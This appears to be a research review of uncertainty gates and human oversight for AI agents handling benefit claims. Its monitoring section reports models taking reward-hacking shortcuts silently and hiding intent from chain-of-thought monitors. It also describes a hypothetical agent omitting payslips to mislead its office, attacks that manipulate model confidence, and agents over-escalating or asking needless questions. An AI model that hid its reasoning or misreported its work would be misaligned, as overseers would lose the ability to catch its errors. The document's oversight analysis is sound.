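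Researchers call a severe fall in entropy "entropy collapse", and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes it as a consistent finding. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured the entropy of the first token, which depends only on the prompt. This entropy fell steadily during training, mostly on samples that earned high rewards, and the outputs became more alike.

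Researchers agree less about the cause. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including technical limits on each update and premature confidence at a few important decision points. Jin and colleagues traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens from above-average solutions, and found that less varied training data made it worse. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to tokens in correct solutions that the model has already mastered. When training skipped those tokens, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested.

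### Fewer errors or surer errors?

A fall in average entropy can be good or bad news. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two cases by splitting the average token entropy:

*H* = *p*₊*H*₊ + *p*₋*H*₋

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of right and wrong outputs, and *H*₊ and *H*₋ are their average entropies. Here are two imaginary updates to a claims agent:

| | Share wrong | Entropy when right | Entropy when wrong | Average entropy |
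|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20% | 0.2 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Update that halves the errors | 10% | 0.2 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Update that makes errors look surer | 20% | 0.2 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.22 bits |

The average falls by the same amount in both cases. But after the second update, a gate with a threshold of 0.35 bits would release a typical error that it used to send to review.

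Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. One version had pushed entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the finished models still got 39% and 29% of MATH-500 problems wrong. Another version gave the smaller model one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies. The level of entropy is therefore a poor guide to how many errors remain. Each model was trained only once with each version, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

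Token entropy still carried some information about correctness after training. In all 12 model versions compared, wrong solutions had higher average entropy than right ones. Hard questions could have caused this difference, but it remained clear in 10 of the 12 when the comparison included only questions that a model had answered correctly at least eight times and incorrectly at least eight times. A gate could therefore still use entropy to rank these models' outputs, but a threshold set before training would probably be too high.

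The trained models also used fewer distinct methods to reach correct answers. Ten matching answers are better evidence when they come from different derivations than when they repeat the same one, but semantic entropy is zero in both cases.

Jin and colleagues found that before training, the model usually gave right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had shrunk. Both effects grew stronger when they changed the training objective to push entropy down, and weaker when they changed it to hold entropy up. A stronger upward push weakened the effects further. This is better evidence that falling entropy contributes to overconfidence than a correlation would be, though it comes from one model. A smaller gap between the averages also doesn't always mean a lower AUROC, because the probabilities within each group may have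 become less spread out.

### Training that preserves doubt

Models don't have to lose entropy to become more accurate. Jin and colleagues rewarded a model for higher entropy whenever its entropy fell below the level it had before training. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving and ended higher than with ordinary training. The strength of the reward has to change as training proceeds, because a fixed reward makes entropy rise sharply if it is too strong and has no effect if it is too weak.

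Even rounding can affect a model's entropy during training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one training method made entropy collapse when Qwen3-8B practised tasks in simulated apps. After the researchers fixed problems with numerical precision, entropy rose rapidly instead.

However, higher entropy helps a gate only if it appears where the model is wrong, not in the wording of correct answers.

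*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tests a more direct remedy, which is to train a model to state its uncertainty accurately. The training rewards the model for matching calibrated targets derived from entropy. On trivia and search questions, it cut the calibration error from 42% to 7% and raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. On school maths, which was not in the training data, the calibration error fell from 32% to 3%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.67. The model's stated uncertainty on maths was therefore about right on average but still a poor guide to which answers were correct.

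A variant based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, had the same AUROC on the maths questions. Its calibration error was 33%, but an office could correct for that by moving its threshold. Neither version obviously fixes self-consistent errors, because a target derived from entropy is likely to be low for them too.

### Grading that rewards a guess

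*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because benchmarks grade them like students in an exam. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

Suppose two models take a test with 1,000 questions. Both know 700 of the answers, and on the other 300 each has a 20% chance of guessing right. Model A declines those 300 questions, while Model B guesses and gets 60 right and 240 wrong. Their scores depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

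| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 760 |
| 1 point | 700 | 520 |
| 9 points | 700 | −1,400 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Model B scores higher than Model A despite making 240 errors that Model A avoids. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, and 90% for a penalty of nine points. Matching the SNAP office's threshold of 0.92 would require a penalty of 11.5 points.

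The first half of their argument concerns what a model learns from text, before any grading. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but it would score better by guessing on a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

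A model's answers can vary enough between attempts to show that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Semantic entropy over those answers would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three samples, so a gate on semantic entropy could catch this kind of guess.

But the same scoring favours repeating the best guess. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, one date has a 40% chance of being right and two others have 30% each. A model that gives the dates in those proportions will be right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), while one that always gives the first date will be right 40% of the time. Training that maximises the score therefore pushes the model towards giving the first date every time. Semantic entropy then falls to zero, but the answer still has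 a 60% chance of being wrong.

In RLVR, the training reward often follows the same scoring rule as public benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, for example, rewarded only a matching final answer, so "I don't know" earned nothing. This weakens the objection that a benchmark is not a training reward, though it still has some force, since developers need not train a model to guess just because a leaderboard rewards guessing.

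The large differences between leading models suggest that developers' choices matter as well. Gemini 4 Carbon declines far more questions than Claude Fable 5.1, although both are evaluated on the same public benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of post-training have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions, so post-training doesn't always make hallucination worse.

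"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how the main benchmarks score uncertain answers. It argues that adding more hallucination tests would achieve little, because the many tests that punish "I don't know" would outweigh them. But a penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can recognise its doubt. A model that is sure of a misconception would still answer, whatever the penalty. A heavy penalty can also make a model decline questions it would usually get right, which would move work from the agent back to the caseworkers.

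### Training against the monitored signal

A signal can also become less informative because training has targeted it. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, for example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to that reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

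Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with a penalty on reasoning, which was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But shortcut-associated features became 26% more frequent in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less.

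If shortcuts increased in line with those features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. This estimate is rough because the features measure shortcuts only indirectly. But anyone who judged progress by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement.

The result supports a conclusion about uncertainty gates only by analogy, since it is not direct evidence about token entropy, semantic entropy or probes. The analogy is that if training penalises a warning sign, the sign may disappear while the behaviour continues. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that rewarding a model for reasoning that passes a monitor can help when the training pressure is low. According to the blogger thezvi's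 summary of the paper in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models learn to hide their intent under enough pressure.

Some developers train on uncertainty directly. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* cites methods that improve accuracy without an answer key, in one case just by minimising entropy. They work because a model's more likely answers are usually better even before this training. On misleading questions, where the most likely answer is wrong, the same training would make the model more confident in that wrong answer.

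An office could create a milder version of this pressure without training anything. If it tried 20 versions of the agent's instructions and kept the one that sent the fewest cases to review, it might pick the most accurate version or just the one that sounded most certain. To find out which, it would have to check how many of the decisions released without review were wrong.

### Deliberate manipulation

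Researchers have also changed models' confidence on purpose. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) raised the uncertainty of four open-weight models on 97% to 100% of multiple-choice test questions without changing the models' preferred answers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, but many of the answers also changed.

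The first result shows more clearly that confidence can change independently of the answer, as it did when feedback inflated witnesses' confidence. The percentages count the questions on which uncertainty rose by any amount, so they don't show how much it rose. The effect was also less reliable in new settings. For one of the four models, it occurred on only 57% of medical questions.

In both studies the models became less confident, which would cause needless reviews rather than release errors. But staff who face too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and let real errors through. Making wrong answers look certain would be more dangerous. Neither study demonstrates that, but both show that someone who wants to mislead the people relying on a confidence score can change it.

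The evidence on defences is thin. Zeng and colleagues examined them on only one of their four models. Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the common defences they tried were ineffective or made the problem worse.

### Mistakes and intentions

The errors discussed so far have been mistakes, where the model gives a wrong answer because it lacks the right one or fails to use it. A model can also produce a harmful output because it is pursuing a bad goal, and it may do so with low uncertainty.

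Suppose training rewarded a claims agent for closing cases quickly, and the agent learned to leave awkward payslips out of its summaries. It may be certain of both the claimant's income and what to write, so its token entropy could be low and ten samples could all omit the same payslip. Its stated confidence would not help, since a model that misleads the office about the file can also mislead it about its confidence. A probe trained on honest mistakes might also fail to detect the omission, just as some truth probes missed sycophantic lies.

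Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* defines scheming as "knowingly and deceptively" pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's. Uncertainty measures can detect some mistakes, but a model that acts knowingly has no particular reason to show doubt. If it is unsure how to carry out its plan, a gate based on uncertainty might stop it, but only by luck, because the gate doesn't test the model's intentions.

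*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes looking for intentions more directly, by having an automated monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. Developers mostly reward the final answer and don't supervise the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain information that the model has learned to leave out of its answers. Google's accidental penalty put direct supervision on the reasoning, which then became a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

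Google DeepMind's tests measure whether a model *could* scheme successfully. They check how well it can work out the circumstances of its own deployment and find ways around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its goals. If a model passes, it may still have good goals, but its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to scheme.

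## Does intervening where an agent is uncertain improve the outcome?

Intervening where an agent is uncertain sometimes improves the outcome, but it can also make the agent do worse, even when uncertainty predicts failure well. If an uncertainty gate flags a finished answer that is right, reviewing it usually just wastes time. But if the gate interrupts an agent mid-task, the agent continues from whatever the overseer adds, so a needless correction can lead it away from a solution it would have reached by itself.

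Errors also carry forward. If a claims agent mistakes last year's payslip for this month's, every later calculation uses the wrong income, and each may look certain given that figure. Oh et al. point out that some actions, such as changing a database, are hard or impossible to undo, so an alarm can come too late.

Long runs make both problems worse. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete only 67% of 20-step runs without an error. And if a gate wrongly flags just 5% of sound steps, it will interrupt 64% of flawless 20-step runs at least once. (Both figures assume that the steps are independent.)

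### When corrections do more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when interventions pay off. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that the interventions rescue, and *d* the share of successes that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). Suppose a claims agent gets 5% of its cases wrong and automatic corrections would rescue half of them. The corrections help only if they spoil fewer than about 2.6% of the cases the agent would have got right. The better the agent, the less harm an office can afford.

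One study tested intervention using a critic, a small language model trained to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, but the test data came from only 21 tasks, so the score may partly reflect the critic recognising hard tasks. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

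On questions that require combining facts from several documents, even the best version of this system reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5%. Another agent lost about two points, and a third was unaffected. The interventions helped only on simulated household tasks, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time. The largest gain in success rate was from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot with 50 of those tasks had indicated that the gain would be small. In the pilot, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%, and the agent failed 89% of the time.

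### Correcting 1,864 runs at every step

A better-timed correction might have done less damage. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying a correction at every possible moment. Two open-weight agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 932 tasks in three simulated settings. In AppWorld an agent writes code to operate apps, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in WebShop it buys a product that fits a description.

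For each of the 1,864 runs, the researchers replayed the agent's work up to a given step, inserted a message, let the agent continue to the end and compared the new score with the original. They did this at every step except the last, with four kinds of correction:

- **Reflection:** the agent's own model reviews its progress towards the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and, if it finds a problem, proposes a different next step.
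- **Stronger-model assistance:** a more capable model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the next action.
- **Memory-based guidance:** the agent's model compares the run with a list of failures that the agent has shown on other tasks, and suggests what to do next.

This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The researchers also used the agent's token probabilities to calculate 14 uncertainty scores for every step, including token entropy and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own output being right.

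Uncertainty identified failed runs moderately well. In AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 uncertainty scores over a whole run had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of correction. AppWorld scores are either 0 or 1, so the most harmful kind made nearly a third of Qwen's successful runs fail.

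Uncertainty was a much worse signal of *when* to step in. Within each failed run, the researchers ranked the steps once by uncertainty and once by how much correcting each one helped. If the most uncertain steps were the best ones to correct, the correlation between the two rankings would be close to 1. For memory-based guidance, the best of the 14 uncertainty scores, P(True), had a median correlation of only 0.15. Every score had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

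The step that P(True) ranked first was the best one to correct more often than a random step was. Yet P(True) was one of the weakest scores for detecting failed runs with Gemma, and it did worse than chance with Qwen. An office that chose its uncertainty score by how well it predicts failure could therefore end up with a poor guide to when to intervene.

Even knowing where the agent went wrong would not be enough to decide when to correct it. In runs that a correction could rescue, the first step that looked wrong in hindsight tended to come in the last third, but corrections helped most in the middle. The best step also depended on the kind of correction. When the researchers ranked the steps by how much each kind helped, the rankings barely agreed, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. With Gemma, steps with high token entropy were good places for one kind of correction and bad places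 for another.

### A monitor that limits the harm

Li and colleagues used these recorded outcomes to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". VoS uses the 14 scores and the step number to predict how much memory-based guidance at each step would change the final score. It intervenes at most once per run, and only if the predicted gain passes a threshold.

The threshold limits how many successful runs the monitor disturbs. Suppose the training data contain 100 successful runs and the limit is 10%. The researchers take the highest predicted gain in each run and set the threshold so that only ten of the 100 exceed it. They tried limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one that worked best on the training runs. The share may be higher on new runs, because the limit is only an estimate.

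The table gives the results when the monitor intervened during the run. For comparison, the third column shows a simpler gate, which hands a step to the stronger model when the agent's perplexity (a measure of how improbable its own words were) is high:

| Tasks and agent | No correction | Perplexity gate | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
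| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The perplexity gate is the closest to an ordinary uncertainty gate. It greatly improved Qwen's score in ALFWorld, but changed the other scores by only −1.2 to +1.9 points.

VoS can also intervene after a run ends, by returning to the most promising step and continuing from there. Across all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, its gains averaged 7.8 points and ranged from 1.0 to 25.9. The two largest were both for Qwen in ALFWorld, and the other ten averaged 4.9. Limiting the interventions mattered, since correcting every AppWorld run one time lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

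Some of the benefit came from having a second try, since results also changed when the researchers restarted runs from the same steps without a message. Subtracting this effect reduced the gain from 10.7 points to 5.0 for Gemma in ALFWorld with corrections made after the run, and from 1.1 points to −0.1 for Qwen in AppWorld with corrections made during the run.

A benefits office would struggle to build such a monitor. It would have to rerun its agent from every step of many cases in a realistic simulation, because an agent can't unsend a letter to a claimant. It would also need token probabilities, and stated confidence is a poor substitute. Gemma gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and in AppWorld a monitor that used only stated confidence gained at most about a third as much as VoS.

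### Handing the task to a stronger agent

An overseer can also replace an uncertain agent instead of advising it. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen. A small open-weight agent starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 takes over if it seems likely to fail. Opus also breaks every task into smaller goals and checks them as the work proceeds.

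The uncertainty score comes from the small agent's activations. The researchers first recorded its activations on 99 other tasks and calculated the average for successes and for failures. The score for a new action is its squared distance from the average success minus its squared distance from the average failure, so it is higher when the action looks more like past failures. Most of the terms cancel, which makes the score equivalent to a linear probe. LEASH uses it at three points:

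1. Before the task starts, LEASH scores the request and sends the hardest-looking tasks straight to Opus.
2. After each of the small agent's actions, it scores the activations again. The first score above a threshold hands the rest of the task to Opus.
3. After a handover, the small agent drafts its own next action at every third step. If its activations look like those of past failures, LEASH discards the action Opus was about to take and has Opus reconsider with more reasoning effort.

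The researchers compared LEASH with sending about the same share of tasks to Opus at random:

| Small agent | Share handed over | Success alone | Success with random handovers | Success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

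Opus alone completed 72.9% of the 262 tasks at $0.51 per task. LEASH with Qwen3.5 completed two more tasks at $0.41 per task.

These gains came even though the score was a weak predictor during a run. Its AUROC for failed goals was only 0.61 and 0.58 for the two agents with published figures. Handovers still helped because Opus is much better than the small agents, so a needless handover mostly costs money. Even random handovers raised success by 10 to 24 points. An overseer without a stronger agent to hand over to can't expect the same benefit.

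The tasks that LEASH didn't hand over are just as important for oversight. With Qwen3.5, the published figures imply that 94 tasks stayed with the small agent and that it failed 23 of them, or 24%. That is far below its 59% failure rate when it attempted every task with the same planning help, but LEASH still missed those 23 failures.

The evidence for the third stage is also weaker than it looks. With it, Qwen3.5 succeeded on 15 more tasks (73.7% rather than 67.9%), but the success count rose by only five on the 31 tasks where the stage intervened. It rose by seven on the 137 tasks that LEASH handed over and the third stage then left alone, so much of the difference is probably chance variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated this stage's effect. They also note that the score estimates the small agent's risk of failure, not how much a handover would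 help, and that some tasks are too hard for both agents.

### Asking for help partway through an answer

A model can also monitor its chance of success as it writes and hand over before it finishes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as belief updating. Suppose a junior model gets 60% of questions right, so the odds of success start at 1.5 to 1. If its next-token entropy takes a value that is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance of success. The model learns these ratios from past answers marked right or wrong. It hands over to a senior model when carrying on has a higher expected loss than asking for help.

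This method works less well when the model makes confident errors. Shaikh simulated 40,000 questions and made some of the failing answers produce the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failing answers did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because these failures no longer looked like cases that needed help. An overseer who watched only the number of requests would think the junior model was improving.

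The one test with real models used 257 short Python tasks, with a smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model as the junior and a larger one as the senior. Alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the junior handed 37% of the tasks to the senior, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and together they solved 74.7%. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior did alone, because the junior abandoned many answers early. But the senior has nearly five times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes more compute, and the token count overstates the saving.

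Early handovers also rely on weaker evidence. The AUROC of the model's belief was close to chance at the beginning of an answer and reached 0.76 only at the end. Partway through, wrong answers briefly had lower entropy than right ones. The senior model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior model failed, so no handover could have succeeded on those. Shaikh tested only one pair of models, and the real test didn't include the full stopping rule from the theory.

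### Is it pointless to interrupt a confident model?

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) argue in *Test-time Prompt Intervention* that intervening when entropy is low does not help and may do harm. If that were generally true, an overseer would lose little by leaving confident agents alone.

Their argument compares the value of a correction with the average value of what the model might do without it. When the model is almost certain to take one particular action, that average is simply the value of that action. The gain is therefore

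*Q*(correction) − *Q*(the model's choice)

where *Q* is the expected result of each. They then reason that because the model is so confident, its choice is probably the best one, so the gain is zero or negative.

That last step assumes what an overseer needs to find out. Suppose a claims agent is nearly certain that it should approve a renewal, but such approvals are right only 30% of the time. If checking the wage database would lead to the right decision 80% of the time, intervening improves accuracy by 50 percentage points, no matter how low the agent's entropy is.

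Their experiments instead address reasoning models' tendency to waste words on repeated checking. When the first token of a new reasoning step has high entropy, their system tries several openings, such as moving on to the next step or summarising, and keeps the most promising continuation. This roughly halved the length of the reasoning and slightly improved accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 75.8% when the system intervened only at high-entropy steps and 75.4% when it intervened at every step.

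A difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence about safety. The interventions tested plausibly work better where the model is uncertain, since a short phrase prompting it to do something else may have little effect once it has settled on its next step. But a caseworker who supplies a missing payslip gives the agent new evidence, which can be most valuable when the agent is confidently wrong.

### When the overseer is a person

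None of these experiments had a person respond to an uncertainty gate. The corrections came from language models or fixed messages, and people may intervene differently. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models monitored a student's reasoning on brain teasers. The language models intervened in 94% of cases, typically about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened in 74%, typically about three-quarters of the way through. Human overseers might therefore disrupt fewer successful runs, but they might also intervene after an agent has done something it can't undo.

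Agents can waste people's attention too. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked for clarification on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. For example, one asked which draft to send to Sam when only one draft was addressed to Sam. The overseer in that experiment was also a program that followed fixed rules, although human annotators agreed with its judgements.

Agents with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. For most of these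 systems, people's ability to notice errors therefore matters at least as much as a gate's ability to detect them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made a check fail visibly, or had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the other defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

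In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they noticed their inattention only when something visibly went wrong. One had stopped checking closely after the system kept doing good work. An alert from an uncertainty gate might prompt people to look harder, as a failed check does, but the study didn't test one. A confident error wouldn't trigger the alert, so people would be in the same position as the participants who missed the silent defects.

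## How should a gate be set and checked?

An office can set its threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the effort of review, or by choosing the highest error rate it will accept. Either way, it then has to check a random sample of the outputs the gate releases without review. The most important figure is the share of released outputs that are wrong, which depends on both how well the gate detects errors and how many errors the model makes.

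### Errors among the unreviewed outputs

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. Of those errors, 200 are self-consistent, and the gate flags them 10% of the time, the same rate as for correct answers. It flags the other 300 errors 80% of the time.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,500 | 950 | 8,550 |
| Wrong, but varying between samples | 300 | 240 | 60 |
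| Wrong and self-consistent | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,210 | 8,790 |

Staff review 1,210 outputs, and 240 errors remain among the other 8,790, or 2.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the rates alone:

P(wrong, given release) = *mb* / (*mb* + *s*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate of error (0.05), *m* is the share of errors that the gate misses (240 of 500, or 0.48) and *s* is the share of right outputs that it releases (0.90). That is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.855), or 0.027.

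Suppose a better model gets the 300 detectable cases right but still makes the 200 self-consistent errors. The gate reviews 1,000 outputs and catches 20 of the 200 errors, about as many as reviewing 1,000 outputs at random would catch. The error rate among the released outputs falls to 2.0%, but it is already 2.0% before review, so the improvement comes entirely from the model.

The number of unreviewed errors has only fallen from 240 to 180. The office could easily think that few errors are left, because caseworkers now find an error in 2% of the cases they review, down from 21%. The share of released outputs that are wrong has fallen, but the share of all errors that escape review has risen from 48% to 90%. An office that sets a limit on errors therefore has to specify which of these two shares it means.

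The base rate of errors can also rise. If the agent starts work on an unfamiliar benefit programme and gets 20% of cases wrong, with the same mix of errors and the same gate, 960 of the 8,160 released outputs (12%) will be wrong. Confident eyewitness identifications become less reliable for the same reason when fewer police lineups include the guilty person.

### Thresholds set by cost

Review is worthwhile when it costs less than the error it is expected to prevent. If *p* is the probability that an output is right, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. The office should therefore review the output when

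*p* < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. The SNAP office's threshold of 0.92 is right if an error costs 12.5 times as much as a review. The threshold would be only 0.36 at the ratio Bachar and colleagues found in content moderation.

Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. It relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that reviewers correct every error. If they correct only half, a review prevents half as much harm, and the confidence threshold for an error that costs four times as much as a review falls from 75% to 50%. It is rational to review less when reviewers correct fewer errors, which is a reason to measure their correction rate before adjusting the gate.

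The other assumption is that *p* is accurate. If a model overstates its chance of being right by ten points, a 75% threshold works like a 65% threshold. A constant bias is easy to offset, but the bias often differs between kinds of output. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a benefits office could set one threshold for approvals and another for reductions.

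### Letting the model decide when to escalate

Many agents have no separate gate and decide for themselves when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make that decision, using records of real human choices such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model predicted the person's choice, then decided whether to act on that prediction or escalate.

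The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would mostly have escalated even if the prompt had stated an accuracy of 100%. Size and model family didn't predict the threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

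They then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The model was overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, and an office that checked only the average would have missed these errors because they cancelled out.

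Telling a model how bad errors are compared with escalations helped most when the model also reasoned before deciding. When an error was counted as four times as bad as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time at baseline, 64% when the prompt stated this weighting, and 79% when the model also reasoned. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 65%, 76% and 87%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100% when the prompts stated the accuracy, even on a type of decision left out of training. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio. Its arithmetic was still right. It had learned to use an accuracy estimate but not to produce one. An office can do the arithmetic more reliably in ordinary software, so the model is more useful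 as the source of a score that the office has tested on its own cases.

### Thresholds set by an error limit

It is hard to weigh errors against reviews when an error leaves a family without food and a review takes 20 minutes of a caseworker's time. An office can instead set a limit on errors and release as many outputs as the limit allows. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this selective classification and describe it by its coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, and its risk, the error rate among those cases. An office might ask for the highest coverage at a risk of no more than 2%.

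Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that a cost ratio, an error limit and a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which releases the lowest-risk cases first and stops at a threshold. But an error limit applies to the average, so individual cases can be much riskier. Suppose an office has four groups of 1,000 cases each, with error risks of 0%, 1%, 3% and 10%. To release as many as possible at an average risk of 2%, it would release the first three groups and 250 random cases from the last. It would expect 65 errors in 3,250 cases, which is 2%, but each of the 250 cases from the last group would have a 10% risk.

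An error limit of zero is usually unattainable. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a system that decides a case only if every classifier consistent with its training data gives the same answer. If one of those classifiers is the true rule, the system never makes a mistake. But they showed that, even for simple linear classifiers, any system with this guarantee must decline every case in some situations.

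The office has to estimate risk from labelled cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that uses such cases to choose a rule that meets a target error rate with a required level of confidence. Conformal methods give a related guarantee by ranking cases. Suppose the office collects 99 past errors, ranks them by uncertainty and sets its threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest five and going unreviewed, however the model works.

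Meeting this guarantee can require staff to review most of the outputs. In the example with 10,000 outputs, catching 95% of the errors means catching 475 of the 500. Even if the gate flagged all 300 detectable errors, it would also have to flag 175 of the 200 self-consistent ones, or 87.5%. If those errors have the same spread of scores as right answers, the gate would flag 87.5% of the right answers too, and staff would review about 8,800 outputs.

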